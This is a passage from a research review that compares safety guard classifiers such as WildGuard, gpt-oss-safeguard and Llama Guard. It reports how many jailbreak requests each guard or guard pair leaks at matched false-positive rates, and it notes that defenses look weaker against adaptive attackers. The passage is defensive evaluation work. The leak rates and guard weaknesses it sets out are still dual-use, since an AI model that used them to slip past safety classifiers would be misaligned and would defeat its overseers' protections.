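### Pairs of guards at one budget

Karne also tested every pair of the seven guards, counting a request as flagged if either guard flagged it. The best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, leaked 108 requests with each guard at its own 1% threshold, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But the pair also flagged 1.8% of benign prompts.

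| Defense | FPR on WildChat | Leaks out of 344 |
|---|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 1% | 153 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 1.8% | 116 |
| Both guards | 1.8% | 108 |
| Both guards | 1% | 163 |

When gpt-oss-safeguard was also allowed to flag 1.8% of benign prompts, it leaked 116 requests. The larger false-refusal budget therefore prevented 37 of the 45 leaks that the pair seemed to prevent, and adding WildGuard prevented the other 8. With a total budget of 1%, the pair leaked 163 requests and did no better than gpt-oss-safeguard alone.

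Pairing the guards doesn't help, partly because they miss some of the same requests, but also because each guard has to flag fewer prompts than it would alone to keep the total FPR at 1%. At 0.5% FPR each, WildGuard misses 64% of the 344 requests and gpt-oss-safeguard misses 69%. If their misses were independent, the pair would miss 0.64 × 0.69, or about 44% (roughly 153 requests). That is no better than gpt-oss-safeguard alone at 1% FPR, and shared misses make the pair's result worse.

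Other combinations were mostly worse. When either guard could block a request, none of the 21 pairs beat the best single guard at a total false-refusal rate of 1%, and all seven guards together leaked 184 requests. Averaging the guards' rankings of each request beat the best single guard for only one pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which leaked 133. That result is probably partly luck because it is the best of 21, so someone should repeat the test on new requests.

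### Findings that agree across studies

Cunningham and colleagues found a clear benefit from combining guards, while Karne found almost none. The way they combined the scores explains part of the difference. Averaging lets a confident score from one guard outweigh an uncertain score from the other, but if either guard can block on its own, their false positives add up. Karne's best result also came from averaging two strong guards, and averages that included the weak Llama Guard 3 did badly.

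The training data may explain more. Anthropic trained and tested its probe and classifiers on one narrow area of harm, while Karne trained the probes on 3,000 prompts covering many kinds of harm. The evidence supports combining strong detectors that make different mistakes, provided the combination is tested at the same total false-refusal rate as its best detector.

Several studies found that the allowed false-positive rate can change which defense ranks first. Karne found this for WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, and Tehabsim and colleagues found it for detectors that read a model's internals. Defenses with equal refusal rates on ordinary traffic can also have unequal rates on difficult harmless prompts, as shown by Karne's XSTest results and the Anthropic probe's results on science questions.

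Results from different kinds of attack also support testing defenses against attackers who adapt. Both the stateful defense and *BarrierSteer* at its weakest setting looked far stronger against unadapted attacks than against adaptive ones.

Only Karne has compared several guards at a matched false-positive rate on the requests a model answers. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested Llama Guard. Most of the attacks it flagged would have failed without it. Their test didn't match false-positive rates between guards, so it supports this pattern but not Karne's ranking of the guards.

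The evidence that exchange classifiers outperform separate ones comes only from Anthropic's tests. A plausible explanation is that some harmful replies can be recognized only when read with the request. But the direct comparison produced only 15 serious findings in total, and outside researchers would need access to both systems to repeat it.
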